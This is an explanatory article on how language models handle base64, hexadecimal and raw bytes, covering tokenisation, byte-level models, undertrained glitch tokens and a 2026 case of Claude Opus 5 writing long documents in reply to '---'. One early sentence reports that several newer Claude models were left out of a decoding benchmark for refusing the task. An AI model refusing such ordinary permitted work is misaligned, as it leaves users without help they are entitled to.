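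Long strings are hard because a tiny error rate per character is enough to spoil almost all of them, even though real errors probably cluster. If errors were independent, perfect answers on 58% of 130-character strings would imply an accuracy of about 99.6% per character, and the chance of a perfect answer at 800 characters would be only about 3.5%.

These models are now old, and the benchmark excluded several newer Claude models because they refused the task or set off safety filters. In October 2026, *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* reported that a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages from plain base64 and 53 to 55 of 56 from hexadecimal. These totals combine short and long strings. The texts differed from those in Base64Bench, so the difference between the two sets of results does not measure progress.

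Less common encodings seem to be harder for models. In preliminary tests for *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025), models did worse on ordinary tasks when part of the material was in Base32 or Base58 than when it was in base64. This may be partly because models have had more practice with base64. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, suggests that they learned it because many web pages contain it and decoding it helps to predict them. Base58 is also harder to decode piece by piece, because it treats the whole input as one large number.

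### Tokens that cut through a byte

How a tokeniser splits encoded text can make it even harder to decode. Base64 encodes the word "low" as bG93. Each base64 character holds six bits and each letter takes eight, so the letters do not line up with the characters. The "o" has four of its bits in G and four in 9. If the tokeniser splits the string into "bG" and "93", neither token contains the whole letter, and the model has to combine parts of both. If bG93 is a single token, the model can memorise that it means "low".

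The same word can also appear in three forms in Base64, depending on where it falls in a group of three bytes. On its own, "lower" becomes bG93ZXI=, but with a single space in front it becomes IGxvd2Vy. A model that has memorised one form may fail on another unless it has learned the general method. *Base64Bench* suggests that the better models had learned at least part of that method, since they decoded random strings that they could hardly have memorised.

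Hexadecimal is simpler, because a given byte always becomes the same two digits, but token boundaries can still split a byte. GPT-5's tokeniser splits a run of digits into groups of three, according to *AI-rithmetic* (2026). The last three letters of "lower" are 77 65 72 in hexadecimal. Written without spaces, they become the tokens 776 and 572, which split the byte 65.

*AI-rithmetic* provides indirect evidence that such boundaries matter. It found that GPT-5 added numbers significantly more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, so that every token was full. Models that appeared to give each digit its own token did not show this pattern, but they tended to make more errors in lining up digits, so shorter tokens are not necessarily better. An earlier study, *StringLLM* (2024), found that models' internal representations of tokens lack information about the characters inside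 them, including how many there are. Neither study measured base64 decoding, so the effect of token boundaries there is plausible but has not been tested directly.

### Models that read bytes directly

A model can avoid this problem by working with bytes instead of larger tokens. The byte model in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) has a vocabulary of 260 entries, while the paper's token model has 128,256. Processing the same text as bytes takes several times as many steps, so most designs group bytes into patches and run the largest part of the network once per patch.

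In *Beyond Language Models*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024) built bGPT, a model with 110 million parameters that groups bytes into fixed patches of 16. One network predicts the general features of the next patch, and a smaller one fills in its bytes. The model can read files of up to 8 kilobytes. After training on speech, it recognised spoken commands with 96.03% accuracy, against 98.11% for a specialised model. The gap was wider on small images, at 88.69% against 98.13%, probably because reading pixels in sequence obscures which ones lie above each other. bGPT also learned to predict the state of a simplified processor after each instruction, with accuracy rising from 27% with 10,000 training examples to over 99.99% with a million.

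Training on text did not help bGPT predict images, although Chinchilla's results might suggest that it would. A version trained first on Wikipedia and then on small images needed 3.67 bits per byte to predict the images, while a version trained on them from scratch needed 3.49. This agrees with the failure of the small Wikipedia model in the compression experiment. Neither result shows how large a model must be, or how much varied text it needs, before training on text helps.

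The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, chooses the size of each patch as it reads. A small byte-level model first estimates how uncertain the next byte is. *KazByte* (2026) gives the measure as entropy:

H(x_i) = −Σ_v p(x_i = v | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) log p(x_i = v | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

The sum runs over all 256 byte values v. A new patch begins when H exceeds a fixed threshold. The predictable ending of a common word falls within one long patch, while the start of a new word usually begins another. Patches average about four bytes, according to *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026).

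If the small model gave every possible byte nearly the same probability throughout a compressed file, the entropy would stay near its maximum of eight bits and almost every byte would get its own patch. The large network would then run about four times as often as it does for text of the same length. A long run of zeros would be easy to predict, so it would produce few patches and the large network would run less often. These are inferences from the formula, and a small model trained on text might instead give high probability to the wrong bytes, which would lower the entropy.

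Later models group bytes in other ways. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) describes networks that learn where to place boundaries between groups, though earlier versions aim for a fixed average compression rate. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that a plain Transformer with no built-in patches forms its own groupings of text. These models remove the fixed tokeniser, but many learn mainly from text, so they can accept the bytes of a video without having learned anything about video.

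Evidence on malformed input is scarcer. Wu and colleagues converted their audio to one-second WAV files and their images to a standard size and format, and their main experiments do not include truncated, corrupted or mislabelled files. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes ByT5, an earlier byte-level model, as robust to noise, but ByT5 processes text. Handling irregular spelling is much easier than interpreting a file with a damaged header or missing bytes, where one error can change the meaning of everything that follows.

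## Tokens that training hardly touched

Valid text can still reach a model as tokens it has learned almost nothing about. These undertrained tokens have caused some very strange answers. They are also an obvious possible cause of incoherent responses to binary data, because many byte-level tokenisers keep tokens for byte values that never appear in written text.

### How researchers found SolidGoldMagikarp

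Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the problem while looking for prompts that would make a model produce a chosen word. They had used k-means clustering to group the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. This method sorts points into a set number of groups, each centred on the average of its members. Most groups made sense. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token nearest its centre, and the same few odd strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens seldom belonged to the group whose centre they were near.

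The explanation was that many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average for the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that uses GPT-2's tokeniser, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from that average, while a typical token was about 1.0 away.

A web search turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which responded as if " SolidGoldMagikarp" were the word "distribute". Asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". With most of the other tokens, its output stalled after the opening quotation mark. They then tried twelve wordings of the same request on a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, at temperature 0. Its replies included claims not to have heard, different words, insults to the user and spellings of something unrelated. For " attRot", it kept spelling "byellow". Some prompts produced different answers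 on different runs, which shouldn't happen at temperature 0. The researchers guessed that several tokens had nearly equal scores and that rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

They then tested the entire vocabulary. GPT-3 failed to repeat a few thousand tokens, and ChatGPT also had trouble with 374 of those. The researchers called 241 of the 374 "merely confused". These were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133, a group that later grew to 141, caused the stalling, invention and abuse.

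GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, gave them three examples of a string followed by its copy, and then a string to copy. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of 85 anomalous tokens, GPT-J copied 17 and the largest GPT-2 copied 43. All three scored at least 82% on random English words and nonsense strings, and GPT-J copied all 200. A model can therefore copy a meaningless string, as long as the string breaks into tokens that appeared often enough in training.

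The largest GPT-2 also answered some requests by repeating a phrase, such as "I am a dragon", again and again. This is weak evidence that the tokens caused the repetition, because GPT-2 models often repeat themselves when given ordinary English too.

### Two sets of training data

The proposed cause is that the tokeniser and the network are trained on different collections of text. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's collection gets its own token. The network's collection is often more carefully filtered, and if the filter has removed the pages that contained the string, the token remains in the vocabulary but the network is hardly ever trained on it. Many of the strange strings looked like text from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. SolidGoldMagikarp was the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment.

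Later evidence supports this explanation. Land and Bartolo (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024) compared models that share GPT-2's tokeniser. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which learned from different text, had more undertrained tokens than GPT-2 itself. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed cases in both, but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, which has a vocabulary of similar size but whose developers built its tokeniser from the model's own training data, had very few such tokens.

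StarCoder2's makers published the training data for the tokeniser used by this family of code models, so Land and Bartolo could trace several undertrained tokens to one document each. A single file of base64 strings produced tokens such as "BjKPZFq". Encoded data can therefore enter a vocabulary even if the network learns nothing from it.

### Reading a token and writing it

Readers of the 2023 posts objected that GPT-2's embeddings were a poor guide to GPT-3. A language model uses input embeddings to read tokens and output embeddings to score possible next tokens. In GPT-2 the two are tied, meaning they are the same numbers, whereas GPT-3 reportedly keeps them separate. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. A token that never occurs in training is never correct, so its output embedding keeps moving in the direction that lowers its score.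 Its input embedding, if separate, gets no such correction. It stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights.

A token's distance from the vocabulary's average is therefore an unreliable sign that training hardly touched it. In the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, the anomalous tokens were mostly among the nearest to the average, but in the largest GPT-2 they tended to be among the farthest. Rumbelow and Watkins could not check GPT-3's embeddings because OpenAI had not published them. The objection does not undermine the general explanation, because they had observed GPT-3's odd answers directly, and GPT-J failed on the same tokens despite having separate embeddings.

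It does complicate the repetition test. To repeat a token, a model has to read it and then write it, and either step can fail. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) deals with writing. A model scores token i by multiplying its internal state h with the token's output embedding w_i. Suppose w_i lies inside the region that the other embeddings surround, so that it is a weighted average of them, with weights λ_j that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

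h · w_i = Σ_j λ_j (h · w_j)

The token's score is always an average of other tokens' scores, so it can never be the highest, and greedy decoding will never choose the token. This explains some, but not all, of the cases where models could not repeat a string, and it doesn't explain how the embeddings ended up in those positions. When somebody pastes a file, the model at first only has to read the tokens, so a failure to repeat a token may overstate how much that token would disturb an answer about something else.

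### The detection method in *Fishing for Magikarp*

Land and Bartolo developed a procedure for finding undertrained tokens, which had been discovered by chance in 2023. It works on any model with public parameters and a tokeniser that uses byte pair encoding.

The method first uses the tokeniser to convert each token to text and back. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original. The method sets aside these unreachable tokens, along with tokens that hold only part of a UTF-8 character, because neither kind can go into a text prompt.

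Next they rank the remaining tokens by how little training each appears to have had. In models with separate embeddings, they use the length of the input embedding, since an unused one tends to stay short. In models with tied embeddings they need a few tokens that training certainly never used, such as placeholders reserved for later. They average the output embeddings of this reference set to get a vector u_ref, and compute the cosine distance of every token i from it:

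C_i = 1 − (E_i · u_ref) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

Here E_i is the token's output embedding. The distance is 0 if E_i and the reference vector point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, with a reference of (1, 0), a token at (2, 0) has a distance of 0 and a token at (3, 4) has a distance of 0.4. The token at (2, 0) would be the one suspected of being undertrained, because training pushes all unused tokens in much the same way.

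The ranking has no natural cut-off, so as a last step Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model itself. They use repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token almost certain to come next. They confirm a token as undertrained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

On OLMo, a model with public training data, the method's rankings closely followed how often each token occurred in training, even among common tokens. Running the prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary found 191 tokens that failed. Of them, 175 were in the top 2% of the rankings, so testing only that 2% misses few.

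The table shows results for some of the models they tested. The last column divides the confirmed tokens by the size of the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
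| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo estimate that undertrained tokens usually make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The Qwen figure may be too low, since they tested only 2% of its vocabulary and 83% of those tokens failed. Qwen's builders had started with an OpenAI vocabulary and added about 50,000 tokens, including archaic Chinese characters and unused Korean syllables.

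Closed models allow only indirect tests, so Land and Bartolo asked them to repeat strings that were undertrained in open models with the same or a related tokeniser. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Some of these models then could not tell the original string from their own wrong version, and some answers degraded into repetition. One Chinese character appeared to make GPT-4o end its answer. A few strings caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which has a different tokeniser. The checks were brief and gave no failure rates, but they are the most direct evidence linking undertrained tokens to repetition loops in commercial chat models.

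### The share of current vocabularies

Other researchers have since changed how such tokens are found and defined. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two search methods, GlitchHunter and GlitchMiner. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of embeddings, and its developers studied 182,517 tokens in seven models. GlitchMiner looks for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, so it does not depend on a particular pattern in the embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025) adapts Land and Bartolo's reference vector to compare two tokenisers, by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in training and looking for real tokens close to them. It found far fewer such tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary held phrases of several words instead of increasingly rare word fragments. But according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers still rarely identify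 undertrained tokens.

The largest recent count gives a much higher figure than Land and Bartolo's. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and a token was classified as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral 7B, with a mean of 14.88%.

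These percentages don't measure undertraining, because a model can know a common word well and still miscount its letters. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each model failed only the counting test. Excluding them would still leave at least 8% of each model's vocabulary, but models can misspell familiar words too. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 17.17% of its vocabulary and the 70-billion-parameter version on 12.38%, although both use the same tokeniser, so the test partly measures a model's general skill. For severely undertrained tokens, 0.1% to 1% remains the better estimate, though it comes from models that are more than two years old.

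Tang and colleagues also cite user reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist. One is a bug report about an endless loop in ChatGPT. Loops have other causes, so the report does not establish that an undertrained token started this one.

Their repair replaces each glitch token, before the model reads the text, with other tokens that spell the same bytes and that the model handles better. This fixed 85.10% of the failures. In one example, the model correctly described an icon library called "fort awesome", but took "fortawesome", which has its own token, for a game about building forts. Swapping the token corrected the answer. On a sample of tasks such as answering questions about a name or copying it exactly, mean accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The repair didn't change the text, so the way the tokeniser split it must have caused many of the errors.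 But splitting a token also makes it easier for the model to spell the text and count its characters, so the repair would help with some well-trained tokens too.

The study's main tests limited every reply to 64 tokens, which is enough to catch a misread name but too short to show whether an incoherent answer would have run on for thousands of tokens.

### Characters cut in half

Land and Bartolo left out tokens that hold only part of a character. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied these tokens in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. A byte-level tokeniser can split a character, so some tokens end in the middle of one and others begin there. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 such incomplete tokens, just under 1% of its vocabulary.

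An incomplete token can only occur next to certain others, and what it means depends on them. Jang and colleagues therefore expected trouble if two of them met in an unfamiliar pair. One of their examples joins two tokens:

- Token 5502 holds E0 A4, the first two bytes of a three-byte character.
- Token 96808 holds 9F E8 83 BD, which is one continuation byte followed by the complete Chinese character 能.

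Together the two tokens spell ट能, a Devanagari letter and a Chinese character. The researchers checked that the tokeniser splits this text into those two tokens. They kept only pairs that mix writing systems, assuming that such pairs hardly ever occur in training. To rule out undertrained tokens, they ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only the better-trained half.

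They tested up to 100 pairs per model with four prompts that should lead the model to repeat the phrase, and counted a failure only if it got the phrase wrong in all four. They ran the same test on pairs of complete tokens with similar amounts of training. Then they cut the original phrases at character boundaries, so that the model received the same text split into different tokens.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same text, cut between characters |
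|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The tokeniser would never produce the cuts used in the last column, so the token sequences were unlike the training data, and they were also longer. Four of the five models still did better with them, three by a wide margin. This fits the main finding of *Broken Tokens?* (2025), that language models are robust to unusual ways of cutting ordinary text. It also shows again that calling input "out-of-distribution" explains little, because the stranger token sequence was usually easier for the models to read.

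Command R did slightly worse when the phrases were split into different tokens, and Jang and colleagues could not explain why. Command R's vocabulary is about twice as large as the other models', which may have affected how well it learned each token. EXAONE still failed on half the phrases, so incomplete tokens cannot be its only problem.

The failures were misreadings. When asked what ट能 means, Qwen2.5 discussed a replacement character followed by a Korean syllable. It had lost the first character and changed the second, but it answered coherently that the symbol had no standard meaning. Jang and colleagues did not measure whether such phrases make answers longer or more repetitive.

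Developers could remove incomplete tokens before training, or stop the tokeniser from merging across character boundaries, but they can't easily remove every partial character. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokeniser with fewer tokens than Unicode has characters must either fail on some text or allow invalid UTF-8 sequences.

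### Thirteen bytes that valid text never contains

Thirteen of the 256 byte values never appear in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 could only begin two-byte versions of characters that already have a one-byte form, and the standard forbids those longer versions. The values F5 to FF would begin characters beyond the end of Unicode. The other 243 occur in valid text, although some are very rare.

A vocabulary that includes all 256 bytes therefore has thirteen tokens that no correctly encoded document can train. In the 2023 data, thirteen of the 50 tokens nearest GPT-J's average appear only as a replacement character, and their positions in the vocabulary correspond to these thirteen bytes. Land and Bartolo found that F5 to FF were the most common untrained single-byte tokens across models, and used them as a convenient reference set.

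Not every vocabulary has these tokens. Some of the models that Land and Bartolo examined have single-byte tokens only for the 243 bytes that UTF-8 uses. *TokEval* (2026) trained three tokenisers on English text alone, and these have even fewer. The training program created single-byte tokens only for values that occurred in the sample, so the tokenisers cannot represent any other byte.

If a program passed a file's raw bytes to a tokeniser that has tokens for all 256 byte values, the model would often receive the untrained tokens. Compressed data is close to random, so about 5% of its bytes would be among the thirteen values. But chat services normally handle messages as text. A service that replaces invalid bytes when it decodes a file turns each of the thirteen into the replacement character, which is common enough on badly converted web pages that models have probably learned it. Hexadecimal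 and base64 avoid the thirteen bytes too. A service that requires valid UTF-8, as Codex does for piped prompts, rejects the file.

The 2023 experiment fits this account. The thirteen byte tokens are missing from Rumbelow and Watkins's list of 141 troublesome tokens, even though they are among the nearest to GPT-J's average embedding. The prompts were text, so the byte tokens probably never reached GPT-3. Cursor had also converted the video to text, so untrained tokens for the thirteen bytes almost certainly did not contribute to what happened there.

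### Rare tokens that survive decoding

Binary data is more likely to reach a model as untrained tokens through control characters, which are valid UTF-8 and pass through decoding unchanged. Land and Bartolo found that in GPT-2 every ASCII control character except the line break appeared untrained, including the tab. These make up 32 of the 256 byte values, so about one byte in eight of a compressed file would reach GPT-2 as an untrained token even after decoding. Of the 141 tokens that caused problems in GPT-3 and ChatGPT, 24 were control characters. It is unclear whether current models have the same weakness. Builders of later tokenisers and training sets have paid more attention to code and raw files, so newer models may have had more training on these characters.

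Decoding also produces some valid characters by chance. In random data, two multi-byte characters appear side by side about once per thousand bytes, often from different writing systems. A tokenizer could split some of these pairs like the ones Jang and colleagues built, but only if its vocabulary contains the right incomplete tokens.

StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks the byte F1, which UTF-8 allows but which begins no character assigned so far. Land and Bartolo found this gap in no other tokeniser. They found that StarCoder2's tokeniser replaces the byte with the special token that marks the end of a text. Random data contains F1 followed by three continuation bytes, which is valid UTF-8, about once in 16,000 bytes, so a 100-kilobyte compressed file would contain about six false end markers after decoding. Such markers usually separate unrelated documents in training, so they might well lead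 a model to change the subject, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Base64 is less likely to contain undertrained tokens than "BjKPZFq" might suggest. A given string of seven base64 characters occurs by chance about once in 4.4 trillion positions, and the 15 MB video would have become only 20 million characters. Shorter tokens would occur far more often, but tokens of two or three letters have usually had plenty of training in ordinary text.

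The thirteen impossible bytes can therefore explain very little of the failure on pasted binary data. Undertrained tokens for control characters and accidental pairs might explain some of it, but this is conjecture. The experiments place one bad token or phrase in an otherwise clear request, and the model usually misreads that string, whereas a pasted file might contain thousands of bad tokens and no clear request. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by giving an open model a decoded file with and without its control characters, keeping the length in tokens the same, and comparing the answers.

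## Claude Opus 5 and the message of three dashes, July 2026

In July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered a message containing only three hyphens with a short story, an essay or a technical specification thousands of words long. Rare tokens cannot explain this failure. Writers of plain-text documents often separate sections with a line of three hyphens, so the string is very common in training data that includes web pages and code.

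Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, covered the release of Opus 5 on 24 July. On 27 July an X user called merlin posted a text that reliably produced strange answers, even with the app's memory of earlier chats switched off. Another user, Fernando, traced a similar problem to a divider of three spaced dashes. His screenshots showed replies that began with a colon, as if continuing a sentence. He guessed that the model was treating the user's turn as unfinished.

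The next day a blogger measured the effect and published the results as *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things. The blogger made 649 calls to the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and 720 through Anthropic's own API, its interface for other programs. Most of the tests had no system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation.

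Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed the work and recalculated the statistics, and its objections led to the removal of two findings. The blogger directed the work, paid for the calls and put the scripts, raw answers and withdrawn claims in a public repository. The study was not peer reviewed. Using the tested model as the analyst matters little for token counts, which come from the service, but it matters more for judgments about what kind of text an answer was.

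### Which messages produced documents

An early test sent 15 short messages in 72 calls.

| Message | Mean output tokens | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | Document |
| `----------` | 1,399 | Document |
| `---` | 1,326 | Document |
| `___` | 666 | Document |
| `===` | 464 | Document |
| `***` | 254 | Document |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, a vertical bar, `...`, `1.`, `>` | 84–223 | No document |
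| `--` | 96 | Remark that the message looks empty |
| `-` | 91 | Remark that the message looks empty |
| `hi` | 34 | Ordinary reply |

Several of these strings have a meaning in Markdown, a way of formatting plain text. Two hash signs begin a heading, and three hyphens, underscores or asterisks draw a line across the page. The blogger concluded that Markdown syntax was the trigger, because `<hr>`, the HTML code for the same line, had no effect.

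The results only partly fit that rule. A single hyphen, "1." and ">" are also valid Markdown, for an empty list item or quotation, but none of them produced documents. A row of equals signs did produce documents, although it marks a heading only when it is under a line of text. A better description is that the messages that produced documents mark a heading or a section break, after which a document normally continues, although `<hr>` is an exception.

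The ranking within the table is not reliable either, because there were fewer than five calls per message on average and the answers varied widely in length. Ten identical calls with `---` returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens each. *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, by thezvi, gives a price of $25 per million output tokens, so the shortest answer cost about 0.04 cents and the longest about 12 cents.

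The model ended all ten answers itself, before the length limit, each time after finishing what it had begun to write. An answer of 17 tokens has room for little more than a request for clarification. The first few sampled tokens probably determine whether the model writes a short reply like that or opens with a title and goes on to complete a whole document.

### Continuing the user's text

Some answers began in the middle of a word or clause. One started with "'d like you to write", without the initial "I". The blogger considered whether the serving software was exposing part of its hidden chat template or the model was continuing the user's own text.

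To test whether the model was leaking a piece of template, the study used a message containing only the start of a file header for a website-building program, which was three hyphens and the line "layout: post". A leaked template would be the same whatever the user had typed. Instead, answers began with "_id:", "_title:" and "_categories:", which continue the user's last word to make "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". Another answer began with ": draft" and went on to a header for an unfinished poem, half of the poem, and a note in which the supposed poet wondered whether to keep going. The model had evidently based its answer on exactly how the message ended, so the blogger dropped the leaked-template explanation.

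A second test checked whether any unfinished text would have the same effect. Given "The quick brown fo", the model replied in all 12 calls that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the text was a file header that broke off mid-word, at "title: The Carto", the model's answers continued the document. One began ": The Cartographer's Confession", which restarts the title instead of completing the broken word. This example is therefore clearer evidence that the model continued the document than that it continued the text letter by letter.

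The marker that closes the user's turn was most likely in place, and the model probably continued the message anyway because it looked like part of a document. The header test does not rule out a fault in the serving software that dropped the marker, but the plain sentence is evidence against one. Without the marker, the model should also have continued "The quick brown fo", the start of one of the most familiar sentences in English, and it did not. The effect also appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, which suggests that a serving fault was not the cause, although the two services may prepare prompts in the same way.

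### A loop after the right reply

One answer in the study turned into a repetition loop. The blogger had disabled thinking, the separate reasoning that Opus 5 can write before its reply, but the visible answer opened with the tag that normally marks such reasoning. The tag was followed by correct reasoning that the message was empty and that the reply should be a question about what the user wanted. By character 1,488, the answer contained a suitable two-sentence reply and a note approving it.

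The model went on to write in at least six different ways that the reasoning was over, followed by lines of a single word. Of the answer's 262 non-blank lines, 195 had fewer than 12 characters. "Done." appeared 27 times, "Final." 23 times, "Answer." 22 times and "End." 19 times. These and four similar words made up 158 of the lines. At character 5,333 the model wrote that it was stuck in a loop, and it then gave the reply it had drafted about 4,000 characters earlier.

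This is a single answer, and the blog gives no rate for such loops. The model interpreted the input correctly before it began looping, so these loops are not always caused by a failure to make sense of the input. The stray tag may have contributed, though nobody has tested this. Reasoning normally ends with a closing tag, after which the reply begins, so the end-of-turn token may have been improbable while the text still looked like reasoning.

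### The system prompt as a remedy

The study varied the system prompt and the thinking setting on Anthropic's API while keeping the message at `---`. With adaptive thinking, the model determines how much to reason before it answers.

| Setting | Answers that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7–10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, adaptive thinking | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking disabled | 9 of 12 |
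| "You are a helpful assistant.", adaptive thinking | 1 of 12 |
| One line describing a chat with a user | 0 of 24 |

When the system prompt told the model that it was Claude and was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, all 24 answers asked for clarification. The usual short instruction to be helpful had little or no effect, so a system prompt alone is not enough. It seems to work only if it mentions a user and a conversation, which makes an empty message the most likely interpretation of three dashes.

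Thinking helped only in combination with a system prompt. The Bedrock runs had suggested that it also helped without one, because the mean answer fell from 2,794 tokens with thinking disabled to 209 at the highest effort setting. But each of those averages came from four calls, and the larger runs on Anthropic's API did not reproduce the drop.

These samples are small too. If the true rate of documents under the successful prompt were 12%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 calls. Nine in 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 95%. The gap between the two prompts is too wide to be due to chance, but a developer could not use these figures to estimate how often the failure would occur among millions of messages.

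Austin's Nerdy Things concluded that ordinary chatbots were safe from the effect because nearly all of them have a fuller system prompt. Reports of the effect in Claude's own app soon cast doubt on that conclusion.

### "See the below" in Claude's app

On 29 July, Matt Henderson introduced a different trigger in a post on X, the words "see the below" followed by a dash. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) traces how it spread from X to the LessWrong forum and Reddit. Nicholls, who studies how chatbots can reinforce delusions, then generated several hundred answers in the app, many with variants of the phrase.

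This trigger is plain English. Like the dashes, it suggests that a text is about to follow. That may be why it differs from "The quick brown fo", which breaks off mid-word and looks like an accident. According to the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a noun in the message influences the output. "See the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a good one. This failed when the noun named something a user would normally attach as a file.

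Claude's app adds saved memories to the prompt, and the answers Nicholls received were full of names and projects from them. One answer was an accurate short biography of Nicholls's father, and others were a journal's rejection of a study Nicholls had never conducted and a conversation about a real paper. The memories gave the model plenty of evidence that it was dealing with a particular user, but it still continued the message. The one-line remedy may work only against bare dashes, or only when nothing else in the prompt supplies material for a document. No controlled test has combined that line with the phrase.

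Success varied widely from person to person. One reader of the forum post got continuations about 70% of the time after switching to a different dash. Another failed more than 30 times in the app but succeeded through the API with both Opus 5 and Claude Fable. A third compared accounts on the same subscription and suspected that some could not show the behaviour, perhaps because Anthropic routed their requests differently. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* and Nicholls both found that Opus 4.8, the previous version, had the same fault.

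Anthropic does not appear to have explained the failure or announced a fix. Nicholls knew of no public comment from the company and reported that the phrase had not worked reliably on Opus 5 since 2 August, while Opus 4.8 remained easier to trigger. A forum reader believed that the app had received a patch. An unannounced fix to the model could explain both observations, but so could a change to the app's instructions or to how requests are routed. Repeating the `---` test through the API without a system prompt would show whether the model itself had changed.

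### Near-empty prompts without a chat template

It is not unusual for a model to continue a fragment when it has no sign of a user. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, measured what chat models write in that situation. They removed the chat template from 16 open models in four families, so each model received a short prompt with no markers around it.

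The 36 prompts came in six styles: conversational openings such as "Actually,", invitations to reason such as "Let's break this down.", statements, questions, the first words of a research paper, and punctuation alone, such as a question mark. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, at a temperature of 1 and with nucleus sampling at 0.9, for a total of 256,000 texts.

Most of the texts were coherent and looked like pages of programming problems, fiction, Bible study or exam questions. When Kwon and Zou put the same prompts inside a standard chat template, the models often gave a short answer asking what the user wanted. They report no rate for this, but the contrast shows that much of a chat model's tendency to reply depends on the template. Unlike the open models, which continued the text when the template's markers were missing, Opus 5 did so with the markers presumably present.

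Kwon and Zou classed 6.8% of all texts as degenerate, meaning that a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. The rate ranged from 1.9% for the DeepSeek models to 10.3% for the Qwen models. Seven of the 16 models were Qwen and only two were DeepSeek, so the overall figure depends heavily on Qwen. The Llama and GPT-OSS models must have averaged a little under 5%.

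Over 96% of the repetitions continued to the token limit. They started after an average of 2,972 characters in DeepSeek's texts, 6,314 in Qwen's and 6,922 in those of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models. A test with a limit of a few hundred tokens would have missed most of them.

Some of the repeated phrases, like "Done." in the earlier loop, are ways to end a reply. Polite closing formulas such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of those from GPT-OSS. In a normal chat, such phrases come just before the end-of-turn token. The models may have kept writing endings because that token was less likely without the template, but Kwon and Zou did not measure its probability.

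Their rates cannot serve as a benchmark for Opus 5 because the blog study did not count loops. The study's best example might not have met Kwon and Zou's definition, since its one-word lines occurred different numbers of times and so cannot have followed one fixed cycle throughout.

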